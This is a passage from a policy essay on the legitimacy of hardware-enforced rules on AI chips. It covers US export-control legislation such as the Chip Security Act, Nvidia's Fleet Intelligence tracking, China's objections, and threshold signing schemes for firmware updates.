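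They also presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information others need to judge it, just as a buyer suspects a used car that the seller won't let a mechanic inspect. This shortcut is useful because anyone can see whether a chip authority publishes its licence refusals, even though an outsider may struggle to prove that a refusal was unfair.

These standards are probably too weak for an authority that could halt chips. Buchanan and Keohane designed them for institutions that generally lack coercive power, and they note that theories of the state usually set stricter standards. A country that loses a WTO case can refuse to comply and accept the consequences, but an operator whose licence has expired can't choose to keep running the chips.

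### Who is bound by a chip sold abroad?

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys chips that enforce a rule written in Washington. It rents them to an Indonesian university, which trains a model that a hospital in Jakarta uses to read scans. If the chips stop working, the company loses revenue, the university loses its training run, and the hospital may lose a diagnostic tool. Only the company has a contract with the manufacturer. Whether American law applies to the chips is a separate question.

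Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between the parties to whom an institution addresses its rules and the wider group those rules affect. They criticise democracies for neglecting the second group when it lives abroad. For chips, it makes sense to count both the company and the university as bound, since the rule stops each from doing something it would otherwise do. The rule-maker owes them notice, reasons and a way to object. It owes the hospital at least some consideration of its patients' interests. It owes similar consideration to people who own no chips but would suffer if somebody trained a dangerous model, and their interests may outweigh the company's.

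A manufacturer might reply that the Malaysian company agreed to the rule when it bought the chips. How much that agreement matters depends on what else the company could have bought. Buchanan and Keohane argue that consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary, and that a weak state can hardly stay out of the WTO. Buyers of AI chips often have few choices too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, that only 30 of those offer AI chips in them, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance. The agreement matters even less if the rule arrives in a firmware update two years after the sale, because the buyer hadn't seen the rule when it bought the chips.

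*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to check compliance, handle disputes and adapt standards to local conditions. The Malaysian company could then complain to an authority closer to home, but it would have little say over the rule unless that authority could also change it or refuse to apply it.

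### Why automatic enforcement needs more justification

Legal scholars have studied a similar problem in software since the early years of the internet. Lawrence Lessig argued that four things regulate people (law, social norms, markets and architecture) and that on a computer the architecture is code. *Digisprudence* (Diver, 2022) quotes his remark that architecture "determines what people can and cannot do". Lessig feared that governments would press designers to build in back doors, and he saw open source code as a safeguard.

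FlexHEG's designers also want open code. Diver thinks this kind of transparency leaves out how code is made. Published firmware would let anyone see that a chip stops at 10^26 operations, but it wouldn't show who proposed the figure or which alternatives the engineers rejected. He argues that people who shape citizens' behaviour through code should have to meet standards of legitimacy before they release it, as legislators do.

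COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism*, a summary of his doctoral research for a project on law and computing, explains why he treats code so strictly. Even in the most tyrannical state, somebody has to read a rule and act on it, which leaves some room to interpret it or disobey. In software, the text of the rule also carries it out, so that room disappears.

Bad laws are sometimes corrected because people disobey them. In many countries a person can break a law openly, wait to be prosecuted and argue in court that the law is invalid. An operator can't exceed a cap that the chip enforces, so there can be no test case unless the law provides another route to a judge. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword, whose work Diver discusses, calls control by design "technological management". His concern is partly moral, since people who cannot do wrong also lose the chance to do right by choice. That moral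 concern matters less for a cloud company than for a private citizen, but the loss of test cases matters for both.

An automatic rule also leaves no room for discretion. A police officer can let a speeding driver go if he is taking a patient to hospital, but a chip would halt a vaccine project during an epidemic if its model reached the cap. The sanction also comes before any hearing, so a company that wins its appeal after three months has still lost three months of training.

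Diver matches the features of code that worry him with things that designers should provide:

| Feature of code | How it could appear on an AI chip | What designers should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules with no interpretation | The chip stops at the cap, however harmless the model | Choice |
| Opacity | The operator sees an error message without a reason | Transparency about the code's origin, purpose and operation |
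| Immediacy | The block takes effect before anyone reviews it | Delay |
| Immutability | A key wired into the chip outlasts the regulator that held it | Oversight |

He ranks contestability, the ability to challenge what the code does, above all of these. Two of his remedies, choice and delay, don't transfer easily to a compute cap. A cap that operators could choose to switch off would hardly constrain them, and a month's delay after a run reached the limit might allow the run to finish. A rule-maker could instead offer both before the rule takes effect, by letting operators help shape it and by publishing it several months before its first use.

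### Harm that nobody can undo

The best reply is that courts cannot repair some harms after they happen. Most laws punish people only after they act, which works if the threat deters them or if compensation can make up for the damage. Neither helps much if somebody trains a model that assists in a mass killing, or if such a model's files have spread around the world.

The strength of this argument depends on a probability that its supporters would have to guess, so it is weaker than it first looks. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Suppose each wrongly blocked training run costs $1 million, and one blocked run in 10,000 would have caused a $100 billion disaster. Blocking 10,000 runs would impose about $10 billion in needless costs and prevent $100 billion in damage, so the rule would be worthwhile even though it was wrong 9,999 times. If the true rate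 were one in a million, preventing one disaster would impose about $1 trillion in needless costs, and the same rule would do far more harm than good.

It also justifies blocking without a human decision in fewer cases than its supporters might want. Large training runs last for weeks or months, so a chip could pause a run at the cap, save the unfinished model and wait for an official to decide. This would prevent the harm while leaving the operator most of its chance to argue. Blocking without a human decision is easier to justify where damage would follow within seconds. It is hard to justify for a location rule, because a chip's extra day in the wrong country seldom does irreversible harm.

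A second reply is that machines are less arbitrary than officials. The IMF could relax its standards for countries with powerful friends, but a counter on a chip works the same way for everyone. This is an advantage for a general ruleset, though it largely disappears once an official grants individual licences. But if an engineer picks a careless threshold, every operator suffers from the same mistake, and no local official can make an exception.

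Together, these replies support automatic enforcement for a small number of rules against serious, fast-moving harm. For other rules, reporting violations to a person who can impose a penalty keeps more of the safeguards of ordinary law and gives up little.

### Four combinations

Whether a chip can enforce a rule and whether anyone has the right to impose it are independent questions, so there are four possible combinations:

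| | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforceable by a chip** | A temporary national compute cap that a legislature adopts openly | A hidden flaw that lets one group of states stop another's chips |
| **Not enforceable by a chip** | A ban on using AI to design biological weapons | A secret order to refuse work for opposition parties |

The compute cap assumes that chips could count operations as Petrie and Aarne propose, though no chip yet does so securely. The legislature holds public hearings, publishes its evidence and limits the cap to data centres on its own territory. Chips pause at the limit, an official must decide within a week, and the cap lapses after two years. Operators may still dislike the cap, but they can see why it exists and work to change it. If the same legislature sent the same firmware to chips in Malaysia, operators there would have much stronger grounds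 to object.

The hidden flaw comes from Aarne and Petrie, who consider whether rival blocs of states could each build protective parts for the other's chips. They think this could work for the enclosure but not for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could plant flaws in the processor's licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips. Such a restriction might work perfectly, but the restricted states would have had no notice of it, no reasons for it and no benefit from it.

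A ban on using AI to design biological weapons would have about as strong a claim to legitimacy as any international rule could, because nearly every state has joined a treaty against such weapons. But a chip could enforce only a proxy for that ban, such as a block on all work with virus data. The proxy would be a different rule and would need its own justification.

The order against opposition parties serves only the people in power. Fortunately, it fails on the chip, which can't detect which party a customer supports. If engineers found a way to enforce it, perhaps by tying licences to customers' identities, they would make the abuse effective. Better enforcement technology is therefore an improvement only when the people who control it have some right to do so.

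### Conditions that outsiders can check

Raz, Buchanan and Keohane, and Diver disagree about what legitimacy is, but their arguments suggest some practical conditions for an enforced rule. An outsider could check each of them without having to settle the philosophy:

1. A named rule-maker publishes the rule, its purpose and its legal basis, and independent engineers can confirm that the firmware matches the text.
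2. The rule-maker publishes evidence that the rule works better than leaving operators to judge for themselves, and better than reporting backed by fines. The evidence includes an estimate of how often chips will block harmless work.
3. Operators and their customers, including those abroad, receive notice and can object before the rule takes effect. The rule-maker answers the main objections in public.
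4. The rule applies to everyone on the same terms, and the rule-maker publishes its exemptions and licence refusals.
5. The rule leaves enough computing available for hospitals and other essential services.
6. A named official can lift a wrongful block and must answer a complaint by a fixed deadline.
7. The rule expires unless the rule-maker renews it with up-to-date evidence.

A rule can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree, as with Buchanan and Keohane's criteria. An emergency might excuse a short notice period, for instance, if the rule-maker held the consultation soon afterwards. A rule that only requires chips to report would need less evidence than one that stops them. Secrecy about who made the rule and what it says is much harder to excuse, because outsiders could not then check any of the other conditions.

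## Who has legal authority over such rules today?

In the United States, legal authority over AI chips comes mainly from export-control law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which chips companies may send abroad and to whom. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without input from Congress. This authority continues after a sale, because the law also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within one. A Malaysian cloud company that wants to sell its used Nvidia chips to a neighbour may therefore need American permission.

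Commerce has authority over chip shipments but doesn't control the chips themselves, and it holds no signing key for their firmware. By December 2026, however, Congress was close to requiring exporters to make their chips traceable, and Commerce had issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips over the internet. Nvidia had also announced that it would make its tracking software compulsory for some customers, which it could do without a new law.

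### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a matching bill in the House. It is meant to catch chips that an exporter sells legally to a buyer in a country such as Malaysia and that smugglers then move to China. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Huizenga's longer version of 28 June 2026, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives Commerce more time and more choice. It would work in stages:

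1. Commerce starts an assessment on the day the Act becomes law. It consults the public and the State, Defense and Energy departments, and within 210 days it tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose.
2. Within 270 days it publishes draft regulations and asks for public feedback.
3. Within a year it issues a final rule. Covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country must then have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have gone illegally to a "destination of concern".
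4. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, it assesses whether to strengthen the mechanisms. It may then require stronger ones.

The Act's definition of a "chip security mechanism" covers not only timing a chip's replies to a landmark server but also regular on-site audits and periodic confirmation from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. Commerce could therefore carry out the Act without any hardware-enforced rule.

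| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way to detect diversion, including audits |
| Who must report problems | Export-licence holders with credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may add a reporting duty to the final rule |
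| Who must supply data for Commerce's register of chips | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, if Commerce asks |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Interfering with smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they function | No such study |

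Congress would require a rule but leave most of its content to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and would have to update the definition of a covered chip routinely. Destinations of concern include countries under a US arms embargo and "any other country determined by the Secretary". The June text doesn't require the Secretary to give a reason for adding a country or to tell Congress beforehand.

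Waiving the requirements would be harder. The Secretary would have to consult the other three departments, find among other things that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, and send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. The committees that received the analysis could object but could not veto the waiver.

The June text also states that nothing in it may be "construed to direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch (a means of disabling the chip remotely) or geofencing (a lock that stops it working outside a permitted area). The Secretary therefore has no duty to require a kill switch, but the text doesn't clearly prohibit one, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers. Nvidia could argue that Congress plainly wanted to keep kill switches out,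 and a future Secretary could reply that Congress would have banned them if it had meant to. The drafters could remove most of the doubt by changing "direct" to "permit".

### Foster's proposal to lock unlicensed chips

Foster's original plan went further than the Chip Security Act. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he would propose a bill requiring regulators to find a way to track whether chips were where their export licences allowed, and preventing chips without a proper licence from starting up. The Act has a similar tracking requirement, but neither version of it contains the start-up lock.

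Foster's start-up lock, which is still only a proposal, would be much closer to the operating licences that Petrie designed. But an export licence normally authorises a shipment, not continued use. Lawmakers would have to decide how a paper licence becomes a signed file that a chip can check, who signs it, what happens to a running data centre if Commerce suspends the licence, and whether the lock applies to chips that companies have already bought.

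### Has the Act reached the defence bill?

According to press reports, the Chip Security Act has advanced in Congress, but by early December 2026 it was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, Ripon Advance reported in *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. MeriTalk reported that the House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two related bills, although the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

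Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on one text. They needed the consent of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for approving export-control legislation (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Scott agreed on 3 December, shortly before he opened a public hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the three bills had changed little in the negotiations, but Congress had not yet released the combined text or voted on it.

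The hearing did not change any rules. Senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and Scott said that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. "This cannot be tolerated," he said (The Thaiger, *US Senate warns China may access US AI chips via Thailand*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the pressure for new controls to reports that Huang had an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's government rejects the allegation of espionage. The scandal may help explain why the bills advanced when they did, but it has no bearing on whether Commerce would use its new powers well.

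### The industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, sent the House Foreign Affairs Committee a letter asking it to reconsider the Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They called for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, and warned that the requirements might cost too much and still fail to stop smuggling, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Other critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, longer than the 180 days in the original bill.

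Another objection is that a tracking feature could weaken the chip it is meant to protect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could compromise the systems the chips power, including those of American allies. Sellers also fear that foreign customers might switch to China's Huawei if they believed American chips were monitoring them.

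The sponsors reply that export controls mean little if nobody can tell where the chips go. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that their chips will not reach China's military. Huizenga described the Act as a way to spread the best existing security practices. The 2025 bill also addressed the fear of lost sales. If Commerce could track chips reliably, it might relax some export controls and let partner countries receive larger shipments.

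The June version meets several of the objections. It doesn't direct Commerce to demand hardware changes, it allows a year for the final rule, and it begins with the kind of feasibility assessment the trade groups wanted, though they wanted it before Congress passed a law. The estimated costs are modest. Transformer reports IAPS researchers' estimates that a firmware update might cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. At that rate, the servers would cost about $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

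Nvidia weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible when it announced that it would require some customers to use its own tracking tool. The security objection is harder to dismiss, because attackers can try to exploit any extra route into a chip's firmware. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs replies with a key it already has is much less exposed than one that accepts remote commands.

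### The remote-access rule

Chinese AI companies can gain access to advanced chips without smuggling them by renting them in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries through which Chinese companies had gained such access. The Standard names Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and dates the announcement to 17 November. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* refers more broadly to rules on remote access to chips worldwide. Eastland describes the rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters large enough to train advanced models.

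Commerce's authority over these rentals is less certain than its authority over shipments, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur doesn't move when somebody in Beijing uses it. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power to regulate such use. Nvidia says it supports legislation to give the new rules explicit authority under federal law. An agency can act lawfully without explicit authority, but Nvidia's support for such legislation suggests that a court challenge would have some chance of success.

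Commerce can probably apply the rule to new chips by refusing to license a shipment unless the buyer promises to screen its tenants, since deciding who may receive chips is central to its existing powers. It would have a weaker case for ordering a Malaysian company to turn away tenants from chips it bought years earlier without such a promise. The defence bill could strengthen Commerce's position, since one of the bill's three chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act, also has provisions on remote access, according to Eastland.

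Eastland adds that Commerce issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Commerce therefore has the legal authority, but the decision apparently came from elsewhere in the government. Even if a cloud company persuades Commerce's officials that the rule is mistaken, those officials may not be able to change it on their own.

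### Fleet Intelligence: a rule in a seller's contract

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require some specialist AI cloud providers abroad to run a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool checks which chips a customer has and where they are, and the results would be available for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional service, and the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News.

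No statute requires customers to run Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia decides who must use it and enforces the rule as a condition of doing business. As long as the requirement is only contractual, Nvidia could make the tool optional again or extend it to every customer without a vote in Congress or a public consultation, subject to any promises it has made to its customers. Nvidia announced the requirement in the same statement as limits on the types and quantities of chips that customers may buy, and said it would adjust those limits over time. The government can press Nvidia to tighten or relax the terms, and Nvidia has good reason to listen because it depends on export licences.

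A Malaysian cloud company that objected to the requirement before buying could negotiate or go to another supplier, although there are few comparable ones. If Nvidia added the requirement after the sale, the company could argue that its contract doesn't allow new conditions on chips it already owns. Even if it won that argument, Nvidia could decline to sell it the next generation of chips.

Mistakes would be harder to correct. If the tool reported 500 chips missing when the customer had only moved them to another building, Nvidia might halt deliveries and Commerce might open an investigation. The customer could ask Nvidia to correct the record, but Nvidia could not close the government's investigation. If the customer complained to Commerce about the tool, officials could answer that they had never required it. Nvidia owes the customer a hearing only if the contract provides for one. Nvidia's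 new chief compliance officer reports to Huang and the board, so an appeal to that officer would stay inside Nvidia.

The arrangement has advantages over a statute. Nvidia can introduce it quickly, limit it to the customers most likely to lose track of chips, and correct a badly chosen setting without waiting for Congress. Nvidia also has a legitimate interest in checking, because it could face penalties for helping a customer evade export controls. Fleet Intelligence, as announced, gathers information for people to act on and doesn't stop the chips.

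If the Chip Security Act passes, Nvidia might use Fleet Intelligence to comply, because software that times replies to a landmark server would fit the Act's definition of a chip security mechanism. Under the June text, Commerce could then demand the information it needs for its register of chips and their users. The Malaysian company's contract would still be with Nvidia, but Nvidia could no longer waive the tracking unless it offered another approved mechanism.

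### Legal limits on US power

The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and an agency such as the Commerce Department has only the regulatory powers Congress gives it. A company can therefore challenge a chip rule by arguing that it goes beyond the statute, as with remote access. It could also argue that Congress delegated too much of its power, but that argument is weaker because the Supreme Court generally allows Congress to delegate decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. A statutory requirement to detect the illegal diversion of certain chips would probably meet that test.

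Congress can still keep closer control over changes to these definitions. A text of the AI Overwatch Act published by Punchbowl News would let Commerce change the technical definition of a covered chip through an official notice, but only after an initial 24-month period and at least 30 days after consulting congressional committees. The June version of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce revise that bill's definition without meeting either condition.

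Export decisions are unusually well protected from outside challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act requires most US agencies to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and explain the final version, and it lets anyone the regulation harms ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Commerce has to tell two congressional committees in advance when it proposes to amend its export regulations, but it usually doesn't have to consult the public.

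The June version of the Chip Security Act calls for "robust consultation with the public", but it also applies section 1762 to the whole scheme, which would make it hard to get a court to overturn a rule for lack of consultation. If Commerce consulted only a few chip companies, a university that used the chips could complain to Congress but would struggle to win in court. The text also applies section 1761(h), which keeps much of the information about export licences and investigations confidential, so outsiders would struggle to find out how often the tracking had led to false accusations.

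The government has a reasonable argument for some of this. If Commerce gave public notice of a ban on shipments to a suspected smuggling hub, the smugglers could stock up before it took effect, and the evidence for the ban might come from spies. The argument is less convincing for choosing a tracking method, because the Act already allows a year for that and the companies that run data centres know more than Commerce about what would work. Export law also provides for a hearing before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, and a company can generally still claim in court that a rule violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute. But it is much harder to prove that a rule is unconstitutional than that it is unreasonable.

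A constitutional challenge might concern privacy. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would verify chip data, how they would protect it, and whether collecting it would violate personal privacy or commercial confidentiality. They suggest collecting only a few critical facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and leaving out the training data. By that standard, a chip's location reveals fairly little, and much less than a detailed record of its workloads would.

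It is also unclear whether the government can make a manufacturer use its signing key. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write and sign software that would let investigators into a terrorism suspect's iPhone, and Apple challenged the demand in court. As Bernabei and colleagues recount, the FBI paid somebody else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so the case did not settle the question. The Chip Security Act would give the government a stronger case, because Congress would have written it specifically for chips, whereas the government relied on a general law from 1789 in the Apple case. A company that objected could also stop exporting chips. An order to sign an update that disabled chips customers already have would be closer to the Apple case, and it would also invite the claim that the government had taken property without compensation.

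These protections mostly help American companies. In a 2020 case about conditions on foreign aid, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Nvidia could bring a constitutional challenge, but the Malaysian company that owns and runs the chips probably could not. It would have to rely on Nvidia or its own government to defend its interests.

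### China's challenge to Nvidia

China's government has objected to the possibility of American control over chips on its territory. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator was concerned about backdoors, which are hidden ways to get into a device or control it. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and that both were bad ideas because hackers could exploit them too.

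Nvidia has the stronger argument on the narrow facts. The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Nvidia can hardly prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden features. Transformer points out that location checks based on reply times don't need a kill switch or a backdoor, and that the Chip Security Act doesn't call for either. A tool such as Fleet Intelligence isn't hidden either, because buyers can see that they are running it.

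China's concern is reasonable even if the H20 is as Nvidia describes it. Nvidia's denial covers the chips it has sold, but whoever holds the firmware signing key could add a restriction in a later update, and Nvidia has to obey American law. The clause on kill switches in the June version of the Chip Security Act would do little to reassure Beijing, because it could be read as allowing a future Secretary of Commerce to require one. American officials would presumably object just as strongly to Chinese chips in US data centres if China's legislature were debating a similar law.

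The two governments also have competing claims to authority. The United States claims the right to set conditions on American technology wherever it goes, and China claims the right to decide what runs within its borders. Under international law, a state generally may not send officials to enforce its laws in another country without that country's consent. A chip could enforce American rules in China without any official crossing the border. A buyer can't consent on its government's behalf, even if, as American lawyers might argue, it freely accepted the chip's conditions as it would those of any other product.

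In practice each government can enforce its position at the border. Washington can stop Nvidia from selling, and Beijing can tell Chinese companies not to buy. Countries such as Malaysia have the same right as China to govern their own territory, but they can't as easily do without American chips. The June text would require Commerce to clarify how its regulations apply in countries with their own data-privacy or data-localisation laws. It would also require Commerce to be flexible where those laws call for it, but Commerce would decide how flexible to be.

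## Who should hold the keys that change a rule?

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished ordinary rules, such as a ban on theft, from "rules of change", which determine who may make or repeal ordinary rules and by what procedure. A constitution that lets a parliament pass laws by majority vote contains a rule of change. Hart thought that a society without rules of change could adapt only slowly, as its customs drifted.

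A chip with updatable rules stores a list of public keys and the number of signatures it needs before it accepts new firmware. These technical requirements for changing a rule can conflict with the legal ones, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the change was authorised. Even if only the legislature may lawfully change a compute cap, an employee with the manufacturer's key could change it on the chips. Carmakers face the same danger. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security chips in vehicles, warns that someone with stolen signing keys could put "malicious but validly signed firmware" on large numbers of vehicles.

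No signature scheme can guarantee that the rule changes officials sign are the ones the law has authorised, because an official would use the same key whether or not they had followed the legal procedure. But a good choice of key-holders makes unauthorised signatures less likely, and makes it more likely that authorised changes get signed.

### Five possible key-holders

**The manufacturer** already signs the firmware on today's chips. It knows the code best and can probably repair a security flaw fastest. It can also limit the damage from a stolen key by copying carmakers, which use a root key to authorise lesser keys and sign firmware only with those. But a manufacturer has a commercial interest in the rules, and it must obey its home government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that chip companies typically compromise on security testing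 because they are racing to release products.

**One government** can act quickly. Its courts can order it to sign or withdraw an update, and its voters can remove the people in charge. None of this helps a Malaysian operator whose chips are controlled by a key held in Washington, and a U.S. election could give that key to an administration with different plans. A single government can reasonably hold the key for rules that apply only on its own territory.

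**A group of states** could hold the keys jointly, an option that was part of the flexHEG idea from early on. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that preceded the three-part study, describes rules that result from "a multilateral decision-making process" and firmware that several parties renew with their signatures. No member could then change the rules alone. Decisions would be slower, though, and the members could still agree on rules that suit them at everyone else's expense.

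**An independent body** could employ specialists who answer to no single government. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues for an institution somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But whoever appointed the body's directors or funded it could use that power to influence it. If the body held the only key, an attacker would need to steal only that key.

**Affected users** know the burdens of a rule better than anyone. But a chip's owner shouldn't be the only one who approves changes to a rule meant to restrain it, because the owner could approve the rule's removal. A wider group that included the owner's customers and the public would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide who belonged to the group and how to count their votes.

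None of the five should hold the only key to a rule that can stop chips. A country could instead require several parties to sign a domestic rule. The regulator would sign to confirm that the decision was lawful, an independent auditor to confirm that the firmware matched the published text, and the manufacturer to confirm that the update would not damage the chips. For an international rule, several governments would also have to sign, and their treaty would have to specify how many must do so.

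### How a chip counts approvals

Under k-of-n approval, a change takes effect only if at least k of n named approvers sign it. The checking routine from Petrie and Aarne is in pseudocode, an outline of a program that people can read easily. Suppose the approvers are seven governments, A to G, and the threshold is five. The chip already stores their names, their public keys and the threshold. The routine then works as follows:

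1. The chip receives the new firmware with a set of signatures, each labelled with a signer's name.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the firmware with a standard formula, SHA-256. Any alteration to the firmware would produce a different fingerprint, so nobody can move a signature from one update to another.
3. It starts an empty list of valid signers and examines the signatures one by one.
4. It skips a signature if the name is not among the seven approvers, or if it has already counted that name.
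5. It tests each remaining signature against the fingerprint and that approver's public key. If they match, it adds the name to the list.
6. It accepts the update as soon as the list contains five names. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

Suppose an update arrives with two signatures from A and one each from B, C, D, E and an unknown party X, but D's signature is corrupted. The chip counts only A, B, C and E, which is one too few, so it rejects the update. If F also signs, the chip accepts it.

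The routine cannot record a vote against an update, so the chip cannot distinguish a government that objects from one that is undecided or has lost its key. The routine also doesn't check when each government signed. Four governments could sign in January and change their minds in March, and a fifth could still supply the last required signature in November, unless the update carried an expiry date.

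It also identifies approvers by name, so its safety depends on who entered the names. If the factory entered one government's public key under two names, that government would have two votes. A ministry that held the keys of two allied states would also have two votes in practice.

### How many votes block a change?

With seven votes and a threshold of five, three refusals block a change, because only four possible signatures remain. Two refusals aren't enough. In general:

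votes needed to block = n − k + 1

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number of votes needed to block a rule change as n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass the change. This is one too few, and the error could hurt a government in a negotiation. If passing a change took five of seven votes, a government that accepted two votes on this basis would believe it had a veto, but the other five votes could still pass the change.

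The formula also shows how well a scheme would survive theft and accidents. A thief who steals k keys can change the rules, while the loss of n − k + 1 keys prevents anyone from changing them:

| Threshold, out of seven | Keys a thief would need | Refusals or lost keys that block every change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

A higher threshold therefore gives more protection against thieves and less against fires, wars and careless officials.

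A threshold has the reverse effect for operating licences, because a licence permits computing and a refusal stops it. Ansari cites a proposal that chips should need licences from all or a majority of a set of governments. If all seven had to sign, any one of them could shut down any operator in the world. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests instead that a licence from any one of the major states should be enough. All seven would then have to refuse before an operator's chips stopped. This is much safer for operators, but a single lenient government could keep a smuggler's chips running.

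### Unanimity or a supermajority?

The basic design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a veto to each of a few approvers, probably major states or blocs. The main alternative lets a larger group of states change the rules by majority or supermajority vote.

Unanimity protects better against abusive new rules than a majority vote does. Under a five-of-seven vote, five governments could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in a sixth country, perhaps to punish it in a political quarrel or to make it share its technology. The paper predicts that major states would foresee this and bargain for enough votes to block changes alone, which would turn the vote back into a system of vetoes. It also suggests that being able to outvote one state might be useful if that state was becoming too powerful, and that governments might accept the risk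 if none of them knew which state it would be. A veto can also be abused, since one approver can demand favours in return for a signature or block the repair of a rule that benefits it.

Requiring a supermajority is usually quicker than requiring unanimity. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of supporting a sensible update and decides independently of the others. Three governments would all agree about 73% of the time, and seven would all agree only 48% of the time, but at least five of the seven would agree 97% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why only a few governments can hold a veto.

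The choice also affects how much risk the system tolerates. The paper points out that under unanimity the most risk-tolerant approver has the greatest influence, because no new restriction passes until that approver is worried enough to approve it. Suppose the seven governments agree on the probability of a disaster, but their thresholds for supporting a compute cap are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 20%. Five would support a cap once the probability passed 8%, but unanimous approval would have to wait until it passed 20%.

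The paper doesn't discuss what happens when the risk falls. If the same governments applied the same limits to lifting the cap, five of the seven would agree once the risk fell below 3%, but all seven would agree only once it fell below 1%. Requiring unanimity therefore delays both imposing a restriction and lifting it, which favours whatever rule is already in force unless that rule expires.

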